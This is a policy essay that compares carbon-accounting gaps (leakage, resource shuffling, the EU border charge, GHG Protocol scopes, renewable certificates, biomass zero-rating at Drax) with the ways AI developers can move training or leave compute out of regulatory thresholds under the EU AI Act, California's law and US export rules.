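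California's law sets a firmer baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that its model adds nothing, but not a competitor's chatbot or its own previous release. New York's law has the same exclusion. It covers only information, and neither state specifies what the comparison group in a company's uplift trial may use.

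## Emissions and AI work that move beyond a rule's reach

A climate rule covers a particular territory, and emissions can rise outside that territory because of the rule. If a carbon price closes a cement works in Spain and Spanish builders buy Moroccan cement instead, Spain's inventory improves while the atmosphere receives about as much CO2 as before. This is the leakage that crediting programmes subtract, on the scale of whole countries. Economists express it as a rate:

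leakage rate = rise in emissions outside ÷ fall in emissions inside

Suppose a group of countries introduces a carbon price that cuts its own emissions by 10 million tonnes a year but raises emissions elsewhere by 2 million. The leakage rate, which is the increase elsewhere divided by the cut at home, is 20 per cent, and global emissions fall by 8 million tonnes. At a rate of 100 per cent, the policy would not reduce global emissions. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if production moves to foreign factories that are dirtier than the ones they replace. Both changes are measured against a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the policy, so the leakage rate depends on that estimate, as a carbon credit does.

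### How emissions leak

The Spanish cement works lost its competitiveness because it paid for its carbon and its rivals did not. Emissions can also move abroad through fuel prices. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall a little and other countries burn more, even if no factory has moved. Investment moves more slowly. A company may keep a European plant running for decades because the plant is already paid for, then build the next one in a country without a carbon price.

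*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies and points out that leakage can also be negative, meaning that a carbon price reduces emissions elsewhere. The price encourages companies to develop cleaner equipment, which factories outside the regulated territory may then buy. Emissions can also leak within a regulated territory. California's cap covers only plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, and modelling studies in the review found that such thresholds push production towards more polluting firms below them.

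### Forecasts and measurements

Most forecasts of leakage come from computer models of trade and energy use. Across 25 such studies, Chen and colleagues found an average rate of 27 per cent, with estimates ranging from −8 to 90 per cent. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, cite one forecast of 130 per cent for the Kyoto Protocol. The forecasts drop as more countries take part. In one model, leakage from European policy through lost competitiveness falls from 28 to 3 per cent if China joins.

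Studies of observed trade have mostly found little evidence of carbon leakage. Naegele and Zaklan's *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2017) tested whether the costs of the EU carbon market had changed trade flows, measured by the carbon emitted in making the goods, and found no evidence of leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled the trade studies that met their standards and found no statistically significant effect overall, although Wang and Kuusi's *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (2024) found some extra carbon in EU imports.

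Most of this evidence comes from years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free allowances. Companies had little reason to move their factories, so we can't infer from these studies how much leakage a full carbon price would cause.

Aichele and Felbermayr found a clearer effect from Kyoto. They compared the carbon in goods traded between 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, and estimated that a Kyoto target raised the carbon a country imported from countries without targets by about 8 per cent. Their method controls for a general boom in one country's exports, such as China's after it joined the World Trade Organization. But the data stop a year before Kyoto's limits took effect, so the result depends on their assumption that countries had already tightened their policies. The estimate also measures a change in imports, not a leakage rate. In later lecture slides, Felbermayr (2018)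 reports that Kyoto cut emissions within countries' borders but had no effect on their carbon footprints, which include imports. This would mean that trade cancelled most or all of the gain.

Carbon leakage varies widely by country and sector. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries, puts the median leakage rate at about 3 per cent and the average at 14 per cent. Most sectors in most countries leak very little, while small open economies and makers of basic metals leak a lot. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, roughly estimates that trade offset 13 per cent of the cuts that carbon prices achieved at cement and steel plants.

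The evidence on investment is stronger. Chen and colleagues found a significant shift of new investment away from regulated places, both among French and German firms and under China's regional pilot schemes, where the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. Evidence on existing operations is mixed. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) found no significant shift of emissions out of Europe among 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) found that emissions from multinationals' African subsidiaries rose as their European operations faced higher carbon prices. Both findings could be right, since Africa accounts for a small part of most multinationals' emissions.

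California's emissions cap, which began in 2013, affected similar companies differently depending on how easily they could raise money. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to plants in other states. Their plants elsewhere emitted 29 per cent more than plants owned by companies with no Californian operations. Companies that could raise money easily showed no detectable change in either place.

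To explain the difference, Bartram and colleagues argue that a company that can borrow freely keeps every profitable plant running, while one short of cash must choose among its plants, and a modest new cost in California is enough to change which ones it favours. The constrained companies mostly used spare capacity at similar plants they already owned, so they didn't need to build new ones. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent, so their leakage rate was above 100 per cent. The study covers only the first three years of the cap and doesn't give a leakage rate for California as a whole.

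### Resource shuffling

Electricity is easier to relocate than steel because it is the same product whoever generates it and it crosses state lines by wire. This also allows leakage in which no one changes what they produce. Suppose a Californian utility buys a million megawatt-hours a year from a coal plant in Utah, while a dam in Idaho supplies the same amount to local customers. If the two sellers swap customers, California's count of emissions from imported power falls by about a million tonnes, but the coal plant burns as much coal as before and the dam generates as much power. This practice is called resource shuffling, and it means that suppliers send clean power to the regulated market and dirty power elsewhere. It has the same effect as the certificates German companies buy from Norwegian dams.

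California's rules ban shuffling, but the ban is difficult to enforce because a swap looks much like an ordinary change of supplier. The regulator has published a list of transactions that it will not treat as shuffling. In a model by Caron and colleagues, one of those in Chen and colleagues' review, leakage is 45 per cent if the state does not restrict imported power, and 9 per cent if imports are under the cap and the ban on shuffling is effective.

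### Free allowances and the border charge

*Europe's Mechanism for Countering the Risk of Carbon Leakage* (Zaklan and Bauer, 2015) describes the EU's original remedy, which was to give vulnerable factories free allowances. A factory with free allowances still gains by emitting less, because it can sell the ones it doesn't need, and it loses them if it closes and moves abroad. But its products stay cheap, so builders, for example, have less reason to cut back on cement. According to several studies in Chen and colleagues' review, the metrics governments use to decide which industries are vulnerable often don't account for what keeps a factory in place, such as transport costs.

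The EU is replacing free allowances with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charging phase began in January 2026, and since April only authorised importers may bring these goods in, according to CMS's *EU CBAM*. Starting in 2027, they will buy certificates for their 2026 imports. Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM First Release of CBAM Certificate Price* (2026) lists the first-quarter price as €75.36 a tonne. Importers may deduct any carbon price already paid abroad and an amount matching the free allowances that European producers still get.

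In an invented example, an importer brings in steel whose production emitted 2,000 tonnes of CO2, and a European mill making the same steel would have received 1,500 free allowances. The importer owes certificates for the remaining 500 tonnes, which cost €37,680. Without free allowances, it would owe about €151,000. Free allocation is being phased out gradually and ends in 2034 under current law. ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets, reports cuts of 2.5 per cent a year for 2026 and 2027.

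The border charge is also open to shuffling. A foreign company with one steelworks that emits half a tonne of CO2 per tonne of steel and another that emits two tonnes can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel at home. This cuts its charge by three-quarters or more without changing its emissions. The EU could charge every importer based on average emissions per tonne of steel in the country of origin, which would make the swap pointless, but then no single foreign steelworks would gain by cleaning up.

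Importers can also avoid the charge by buying finished goods made of steel. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would extend the charge to some of these goods and strengthen the defences against circumvention. The existing safeguards deal with misclassified goods and understated emissions, which are closer to fraud than shuffling is, because shuffling requires no false statement. A border charge also cannot stop leakage through fuel prices, and in the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, it lowers the leakage rate by only about 8 percentage points.

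### What AI developers can move

A training run, like electricity, is much easier to move across a border than a steelworks. A developer can rent chips in another country over the internet, and the finished model is a file that can be copied across a border in hours. Data centres are hard to move because they need land, a large power supply and thousands of chips. A strict rule on training would therefore probably affect where companies build or rent new capacity before it led them to leave existing data centres, much as carbon prices have affected investment.

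Developers also choose where to release a model. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next Llama models, which could interpret images, from the EU because of its "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence then barred European companies and individuals from building on those models. The dispute was mainly about data protection law and whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. In the same month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although it exceeds the AI Act's compute threshold and is much larger than the withheld models. Apple delayed some AI features for European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

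Both companies said European rules caused their decisions, but they were also lobbying against those rules, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Neither case is evidence about compute thresholds, and neither is leakage in the carbon sense. Meta would have released its models in America anyway, so the European rule did not increase AI activity there. Withholding would become leakage if a company put extra effort into other markets to make up for Europe, or used the chance to take fewer precautions in those markets.

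### Chinese training in foreign data centres

Chinese companies have moved AI training abroad on a large scale. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 its rules mostly applied to the physical chip, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chip in Malaysia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training abroad. Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese article on the growing risks of renting computing power in Southeast Asia, reported that many companies settled on training abroad and running the finished models at home, which takes less computing power. It also reported that a White House official in July 2026 accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

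There is good evidence that the export rules caused much of the shift to offshore training. *Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI training to Southeast Asia amid US chip bans* (2025) reports that offshore training rose steadily after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions, kept training in China. Companies had other motives too. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) notes that Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China. Some work had to stay in China because Chinese rules keep private data in the country, and companies need that data to adapt models for local clients.

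In November 2026 several Chinese companies tried to reserve chip capacity abroad because they expected tighter American rules, according to three anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Within days the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule intended to prevent circumvention through "data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the early reservations may have gained the companies little.

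The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The limit equals the capacity of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company can't train a frontier model within the limit. It could rent small clusters in several places, but chips that share a training run have to exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A company's headquarters is also harder to move than a training run, although its owners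 may fraudulently hide behind a shell company.

These cases show that companies can move large training runs abroad within months, but not that a safety law like California's would cause such a move. The Chinese companies went abroad for chips they could not get at home, whereas a developer that left to escape an AI safety law would avoid only some testing, reporting and paperwork.

### Laws that apply on market entry

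The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Suppose compliance costs a developer €10 million a year, moving its training abroad would cost €5 million, and its European sales bring in €500 million in profit. If the law covered only models trained in Europe, the developer would move and save €5 million. Under the Act, moving the training would save nothing, because the developer could avoid the compliance cost only by leaving the European market and giving up the €500 million. Europe can therefore still attract AI work despite its strict law. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the developer sought capacity there, mainly to run models.

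This resembles the border charge on steel, which also treats foreign and domestic producers alike. But shuffling is harder with AI. A steel company may already own a clean plant and a dirty one, while a frontier developer usually trains one very expensive model and sells it everywhere. Once the company has tested that model for European regulators, customers in Brazil benefit from the same tests. Safeguards added after training, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are cheaper to vary by country. A developer could sell a strict version in Europe and a looser one elsewhere, which criminals could then use against Europeans.

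A law that applies only once a model enters the market can also miss a model that a company uses only internally. It has little power over a foreign developer that never offers its model in Europe but posts it online for anyone to copy. California's law applies earlier, from the start of a frontier training run. Its definitions cover developers regardless of where their chips are, so a San Francisco company can't escape the law by renting chips in Nevada. It would have to cut all its ties with California, including its sales there.

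## What companies leave out of their carbon totals and developers out of their compute totals

A company can also lower its reported emissions without moving anything abroad, because it has some choice over which emissions count as its own. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, each company decides which plants and offices to include, then sorts their emissions into three groups called scopes. Emissions can drop out of the total at either step, even if the company emits as much as before.

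### Whose emissions they are

Companies often own plants jointly, and the Protocol offers two main ways to divide the emissions. Under the equity share approach, each owner counts a share of the emissions equal to its stake. Under the control approach, a company counts all the emissions from plants it controls and none from the others. Control can mean either running the plant or directing its finances.

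Suppose a gas plant emits 1 million tonnes a year. Company A runs it and owns 40 per cent, and company B owns the other 60 per cent. If both use equity share, A reports 400,000 tonnes and B reports 600,000. If both go by who runs the plant, A reports the full million and B reports nothing. But the standard also allows A to use equity share while B goes by who runs the plant, in which case A reports 400,000 tonnes, B reports nothing, and neither reports the remaining 600,000.

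Scope 1 covers the gases from a company's own boilers, furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the gases from producing the electricity, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the supply chain and the use of the company's products, and reporting it is optional under the Protocol's main corporate standard. Scope 3 can easily be the largest of the three. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists 86,100 tonnes in scope 1 for 2025, 2.8 million in scope 2 after accounting for renewable energy contracts, and 15.9 million in scope 3.

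Outsourcing moves emissions between scopes. If a supermarket sells its lorries to a haulier and hires them back, the lorries still drive the same routes, but their emissions move from scope 1 to scope 3, which many climate targets don't cover. Alphabet faces a similar choice in the data centres it rents. It counts the electricity for its own servers there in scope 2, but in 2025 it put the building's overhead electricity, which typically runs cooling and lighting, in scope 3. Emissions from that overhead came to 555,000 tonnes, equal to nearly a fifth of Alphabet's reported total for scopes 1 and 2. The choice is defensible, since a landlord usually runs the cooling, and Alphabet discloses it in a footnote.

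### Selling a plant

Companies measure their progress against a base year. If a company emitted 10 million tonnes in its base year and then sells a plant that emits 2 million, its total falls by a fifth, to 8 million, although the plant runs as before. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company that makes a significant sale must recalculate its base year as if it had never owned the plant. The base-year total then also falls to 8 million, and the sale doesn't show up as progress. But the company decides what counts as significant, and it may advertise a target that uses an unadjusted base year.

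In January 2021 Shell, Total and Eni sold their combined 45 per cent stake in a Nigerian oil licence to a local company, Trans-Niger Oil and Gas. The licence included the Umuechem field, which a Shell subsidiary had operated, so the sale immediately removed all of the field's emissions from Shell's total under accounting based on operational control. The Environmental Defense Fund later analysed satellite data and found that flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at the well, rose sharply at Umuechem after the sale. One field can't show that such sales usually raise emissions, and Shell had other reasons to leave, including theft from its pipelines. But the sale would have removed the same tonnes from the sellers' accounts even if flaring had stayed level.

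### Buying certificates

The Protocol requires two scope 2 figures, and certificates like those from the Norwegian dam change only the market-based one. That figure uses the emissions of the generators the company has contracts with or holds certificates from. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, or 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh:

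100,000 MWh × 0.4 t/MWh = 40,000 t

The data centre's owner then buys 100,000 certificates, each representing one MWh from a wind farm. The location-based figure stays at 40,000 tonnes, but the market-based figure drops to zero. At an assumed price of $2 a certificate, the owner has paid $200,000, or $5 for each tonne removed from the market-based figure, which is less than most real changes to a data centre would cost per tonne of emissions cut.

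Anders Bjørn and colleagues studied the use of renewable energy certificates by 115 companies with "science-based" targets, meaning targets in line with the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement. According to University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), the companies reported a 31 per cent cut in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. Two-thirds of that cut came from certificates, and without them it was about 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that certificates bring about no new renewable power. Earlier research makes that likely for most purchases, but it won't hold for all of them.

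In a follow-up, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) recalculated 206 companies' emissions under proposed stricter rules, excluding certificates that failed tests of distance, plant age or contract type. The combined emissions reduction fell only from 21 to 17 per cent, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28 to 50 per cent. A few companies looked better because they had replaced certificates that failed the tests with ones that passed.

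The two figures can differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025) for Meta gives its 2024 scope 2 emissions as 5,967,348 tonnes by location and 1,358 tonnes by the market method. Some of Meta's long-term contracts have helped developers finance new solar and wind farms, so part of the difference reflects real cuts in emissions, but neither figure shows how large those cuts are. The market-based figure gives a contract for a new solar farm the same credit as a certificate from an old dam, and the location-based figure gives no direct credit for either.

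Alphabet also matches 100 per cent of its electricity with renewable sources, yet it reported emissions of 2.8 million tonnes for 2025 by the market method, against 15.1 million by location. Its percentage compares renewable purchases with electricity use worldwide, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another. The market method allows less of this offsetting between regions. In the Asia-Pacific region, Alphabet's contracts lowered its scope 2 figure by only 16 per cent. Two companies can therefore both advertise "100 per cent" while reporting very different emissions by the market method.

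Certificates do much less to lower reported scope 3 emissions. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's market-based emissions across all scopes rose 45 per cent in 2025 to 11.9 million tonnes; the location-based total was 21.7 million. Emissions from capital goods, which include new data centres and servers, rose 58 per cent. A target that covered only market-based scope 2 emissions would have left out almost all of this growth. Meta now says it is re-evaluating the timing of its targets, including net zero by 2030.

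### Matching by the hour

Certificates also let a company count solar power generated at noon in June against electricity it uses on a December night. The Protocol has proposed that large organisations match their purchases hour by hour and buy only from generators that could plausibly deliver power to them. Suppose the owner in the worked example buys 100 GWh of solar certificates, but the solar farm's hourly output covers only half of the data centre's consumption. The owner would then have to count emissions from the other 50 GWh. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh that is 20,000 tonnes, and probably more, because the proposed emission factor for unmatched power excludes clean electricity that other customers have claimed.

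Supporters of the change argue that an account should reflect when and where a company uses electricity. Many also expect that if solar certificates no longer cover electricity used at night, companies will have a reason to pay for batteries, wind or other clean sources that do.

Many opponents reply that the market-based figure already records what a company buys, as intended, and that this requires no physical link between the generator and the company. Others worry about the cost of hourly data and audits. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to scope 2 emissions reporting* points out that certificates could become scarce overnight. If the rule makes claims too difficult, some companies may stop buying clean power voluntarily, and any benefit from those purchases would be lost.

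The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses. *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Todea, 2026) reports that 70 per cent gave hourly matching little or no support. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) shows that companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses. Many of them would have to report higher emissions or pay more under the proposed rule, so the responses are weak evidence of its merits. In July the Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of settling on one. Todea expects no further consultation before the second quarter of 2027.

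Hourly matching would fix the timing of a claim but would not ensure that the purchase led to new clean generation. A fifty-year-old dam on the same grid generates at night, so its certificates would qualify and might become more valuable. Some respondents therefore also wanted to limit claims to newer projects.

### What belongs to a model's total

AI developers also have to decide which computation to count. The formula 6 × N × D estimates the compute used in pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Epoch AI wrote a 2025 analysis with staff from Google DeepMind, whose models these thresholds cover. It estimated that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers have since come to rely much more on computation outside pre-training.

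Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these to classify, since it changes the model's parameters directly. But its operations count the same as any others in a compute total, even though they can improve a model far more. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. Epoch AI guesses that the added training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the score. Part of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question.

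Developers also train models on synthetic data, or text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this text took computation equal to about 25 per cent of the pre-training budget. Biden's executive order left this computation out of the total, and California's definition doesn't mention it.

Reward models are separate models that grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training one can require generating and grading millions of answers, and a better reward model improves the model it grades. OpenAI's researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the computation used to train a reward model doesn't change the parameters of the model being sold.

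Developers may also leave out runs that fail. A developer may train dozens of small models to find a recipe that works, then discard them all. Most of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 probably went on experiments rather than the final training of released models. But lessons from one experiment may improve five later models, and any rule for dividing its compute among them would be arbitrary.

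### The Commission's counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer most of these questions for the 10^25 threshold. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including all training that changes its parameters. They should also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer merges existing models into a new one, the compute used to train them counts too.

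The list of exclusions is longer. Developers need not count:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
- safety tests and other evaluations
- experiments that help only through what people learn from them
- the training of reward models and other auxiliary models
- the training of a parent model used in distillation
- calculations repeated to save memory

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including discarded branches of work, with a few exemptions. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, provided the developer can justify that claim to an auditor. They would also exempt free, openly available resources, but suggest that regulators might still count a component that the same developer released within the previous six months.

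A hypothetical model shows how much the choice of rule can matter. All figures are in units of 10^24 operations, so the European threshold is 10.

| Work | Amount used | Pre-training and later training only | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
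| Training a reward model | 0.6 | – | – | 0.6 |
| Abandoned experiments | 1.2 | – | – | 1.2 |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **11.5** | **8.5** | **9.5** | **11.3** |

The model is below the threshold under the Commission's rules but above it under the broader ones. The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, so if a developer reports 9.5, the true figure could be as high as about 12.4.

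Some of these omissions are deliberate and sensible. Counting safety tests, for example, would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. Leaving out reward models is harder to defend, because they exist largely to improve the main model. Still, excluding them keeps the calculation simple, and a model well above the threshold would be covered anyway. Apart from distillation and experiments, the omissions in this example change the total by less than a tenth, far less than the gap in Meta's electricity account.

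### When another firm modifies the model

A developer cannot restart the count by renaming its model, because the Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life. If the invented model goes on sale at 9.5 and its developer adds 1.0 of reinforcement learning a year later, the total reaches 10.5 and the developer must notify the Commission.

The answer changes when a different firm does the training. Many developers publish their models for others to adapt, and imposing the full duties on every small business that fine-tunes one would make little sense. The European Commission therefore treats the modifying firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is an indicative, non-binding test of whether the model has changed significantly.

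When the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10, the Commission sets the cut-off for modifiers at a third of the compute used to update the original's parameters directly, and counts no other compute. In the invented model that compute is 8.5, so the cut-off is about 2.8. Suppose another firm adds 2.5. The cumulative total is now 12.0, well above the threshold, but the modifier is below the cut-off and the original developer never passed 10. As with the jointly owned gas plant, each party's account is correct, but nobody reports the whole amount. The Commission could still designate the modified model as posing systemic risk if it learned of it.

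For very large original models, the cut-off is higher than the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A third of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a firm could use more than 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming a provider under this test. A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's compute also takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. If the firm doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the cut-off is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model.

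The Commission chose a fraction because a larger model needs more computation to learn the same amount of new data. That reasoning treats a modification as more training of the same kind. But if Epoch AI is right about o1, training that uses less than a tenth of the original compute can transform a model's results. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third, and says it may change its approach.

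### Checking the total

Outsiders could find the gap in Meta's account because Meta has to publish both figures under the Protocol's double reporting, an advantage the AI rules lack. A developer that crosses the European threshold sends the Commission an estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate, but no rule requires it to publish the breakdown. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that lists each activity, the compute it used and the reason for any exemption. A regulator could then see a category growing outside the total before deciding whether to include it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this would add to developers' costs and put sensitive information at risk.

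Cloud companies could provide a cruder check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that the total compute a customer uses on a cluster is an upper limit for any single job there. If a developer rents all its chips from one company and used 8 × 10^24 operations in total, none of its training runs on those chips can have passed 10^25. A much larger total would not prove that any single run had passed 10^25, since it would include experiments and the everyday running of finished models, but the regulator could use it to decide whose accounts to examine. The check works less well for developers that own their data centres or rent from several companies, unless the regulator can combine the records.

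## Why burning wood counts as zero, and whether distilled AI models are treated alike

Carbon accountants can leave an emission out of one account without losing track of it, provided that another account includes it. On this reasoning, power stations that burn wood report no CO2 from their chimneys, a practice called zero-rating, although wood usually releases slightly more CO2 than coal for the same energy. AI developers similarly leave out the large model's training when they train a small model to imitate a large one and count only the small model's training.

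### Two accounts for one tree

Under Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidelines, countries keep separate accounts for land and energy. When a forest owner fells a tree for fuel, the country enters the lost carbon in its land account. Counting the CO2 released when the wood burns would count the same carbon twice, so the country enters zero in its energy account. If one country fells the tree and another burns it, the first records the loss and the world total is still correct.

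The IPCC warned that counting wood burning as zero would lead to under-reporting unless the land accounts were complete. The Kyoto Protocol kept this rule but did not limit land emissions in developing countries, and its special rules on forest management let rich countries cancel much of their own. The EU's carbon market then set the emission factor for biomass at zero, although it does not cover forests. A power station that switched from coal to wood no longer needed allowances for its fuel, whatever happened to the forest. The EU's renewable energy law also counts the CO2 from burning wood as zero and includes only the emissions from producing, processing and transporting it.

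Tim Searchinger and twelve colleagues described this accounting error in *Science*. According to Princeton University's *Accounting error undermines climate change laws* (2009), the error had also spread to a climate bill the US House of Representatives had just passed. The researchers cited a model in which a strict global carbon limit, combined with this accounting, led energy crops to replace almost all natural forests and savannahs by 2065. No such limit exists, so the forecast shows only what the accounting would encourage.

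Searchinger's group wanted power stations to count the CO2 from their chimneys, then subtract the carbon from plant growth that would not otherwise have happened or from waste that would soon have rotted anyway. The remedy is sound in principle, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and this kind of baseline has caused a lot of trouble for offset credits.

The gap is clearest with imported wood. If a British power station emits a million tonnes of CO2 by burning American wood, Britain counts that CO2 as zero in its energy account. The United States is supposed to record the lost carbon in its land account. But it never ratified Kyoto and left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so no binding target requires anyone there to offset the loss.

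### Carbon debt

New trees can eventually reabsorb the carbon, so the argument is largely about how long that takes. Suppose generating a megawatt-hour from wood emits 1.1 tonnes of CO2, coal would have emitted 0.9, and regrowth absorbs 0.01 tonnes a year. Wood's net emissions start 0.2 tonnes higher than coal's and fall to the same level after 20 years (0.2 ÷ 0.01). The forest needs 110 years to reabsorb the full 1.1 tonnes.

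Those figures are for a single megawatt-hour. A power station burns wood every year, so it emits more carbon before the trees have reabsorbed what it emitted earlier. With the same numbers, a station's total excess emissions over coal grow for 20 years and disappear after about 40.

The answer also depends heavily on what would have happened without the wood-burning:

| Assumption for one megawatt-hour | Years until wood draws level |
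|---|---|
| Wood replaces coal, as above | 20 |
| Trees regrow twice as fast | 10 |
| The felled trees would have gone on absorbing 0.005 tonnes a year | 40 |
| Wood replaces gas, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour | 70 |
| Wood replaces wind power, counted as zero | 110 |
| The fuel is sawmill waste that would have rotted evenly over ten years | About 2 |
| The land becomes a car park | Never |

A power station that burned only sawmill waste in place of coal could therefore reasonably count its emissions as close to zero, but one that burned whole trees in place of gas could not do so for at least several decades.

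### One stand of trees or the whole forest

John Sterman and colleagues modelled the felling of American forests to replace coal. In 2018 they estimated that regrowth would take 44 to 104 years to bring wood's net emissions down to coal's, even if the land stayed forest. The European Academies' Science Advisory Council, which represents national science academies, has argued that delays of this length are incompatible with the Paris temperature goals. On this view, a benefit in 2090 does little to help a government limit warming by 2050.

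Annette Cowie and colleagues made the best-known reply in 2021, and IEA Bioenergy, an international research network in which several of them work, takes a similar position. They object to counting carbon from the moment a single stand of trees is felled. If a forest has 50 equal plots and its owner fells one a year while the other 49 grow, the total carbon stays level and no year's harvest creates a visible debt. They also point out that pellets mostly use thinnings and the low-value remains of timber harvests, and that income from pellets gives owners a reason to replant instead of selling the land for farming or housing. Burning coal, by contrast, releases carbon that had been underground for millions of years.

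However, a forest with a steady stock of carbon can still represent a loss if it would otherwise have grown, as Searchinger's group pointed out in 2009. The same applies to a growing forest. Suppose its growth absorbs 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, sawmills take wood containing the equivalent of 60,000 tonnes, and a pellet mill takes another 30,000. The forest still gains 10,000 tonnes a year, so its owner can truthfully call it a growing store of carbon, but it might have gained 40,000 without the pellet mill.

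Cowie's side can answer that some owners would have cleared the forest if there had been no market for low-grade wood, which would make 40,000 the wrong comparison. Both sides therefore need a baseline, and they disagree about what landowners would do without that market. The case for burning wood is strong where mills burn their own waste and much weaker for trees that would have kept growing, but zero-rating treats both the same.

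### Drax

Drax, in Yorkshire, was once Britain's largest coal-fired power station. Between 2013 and 2018 it converted four of its six units to wood pellets, most of which now come from the United States. Ember, an energy think tank, estimates that the station emitted about 13 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, more than any other site in the country. Britain's official emissions total excludes this CO2, which is equal to about 3.5 per cent of that total.

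Drax received more than £800 million in subsidies that year and needed no allowances for the CO2 from its wood. At an assumed price of £40 a tonne, allowances for 13 million tonnes would have cost £520 million, so counting the emissions as zero was worth more than half as much as the subsidy.

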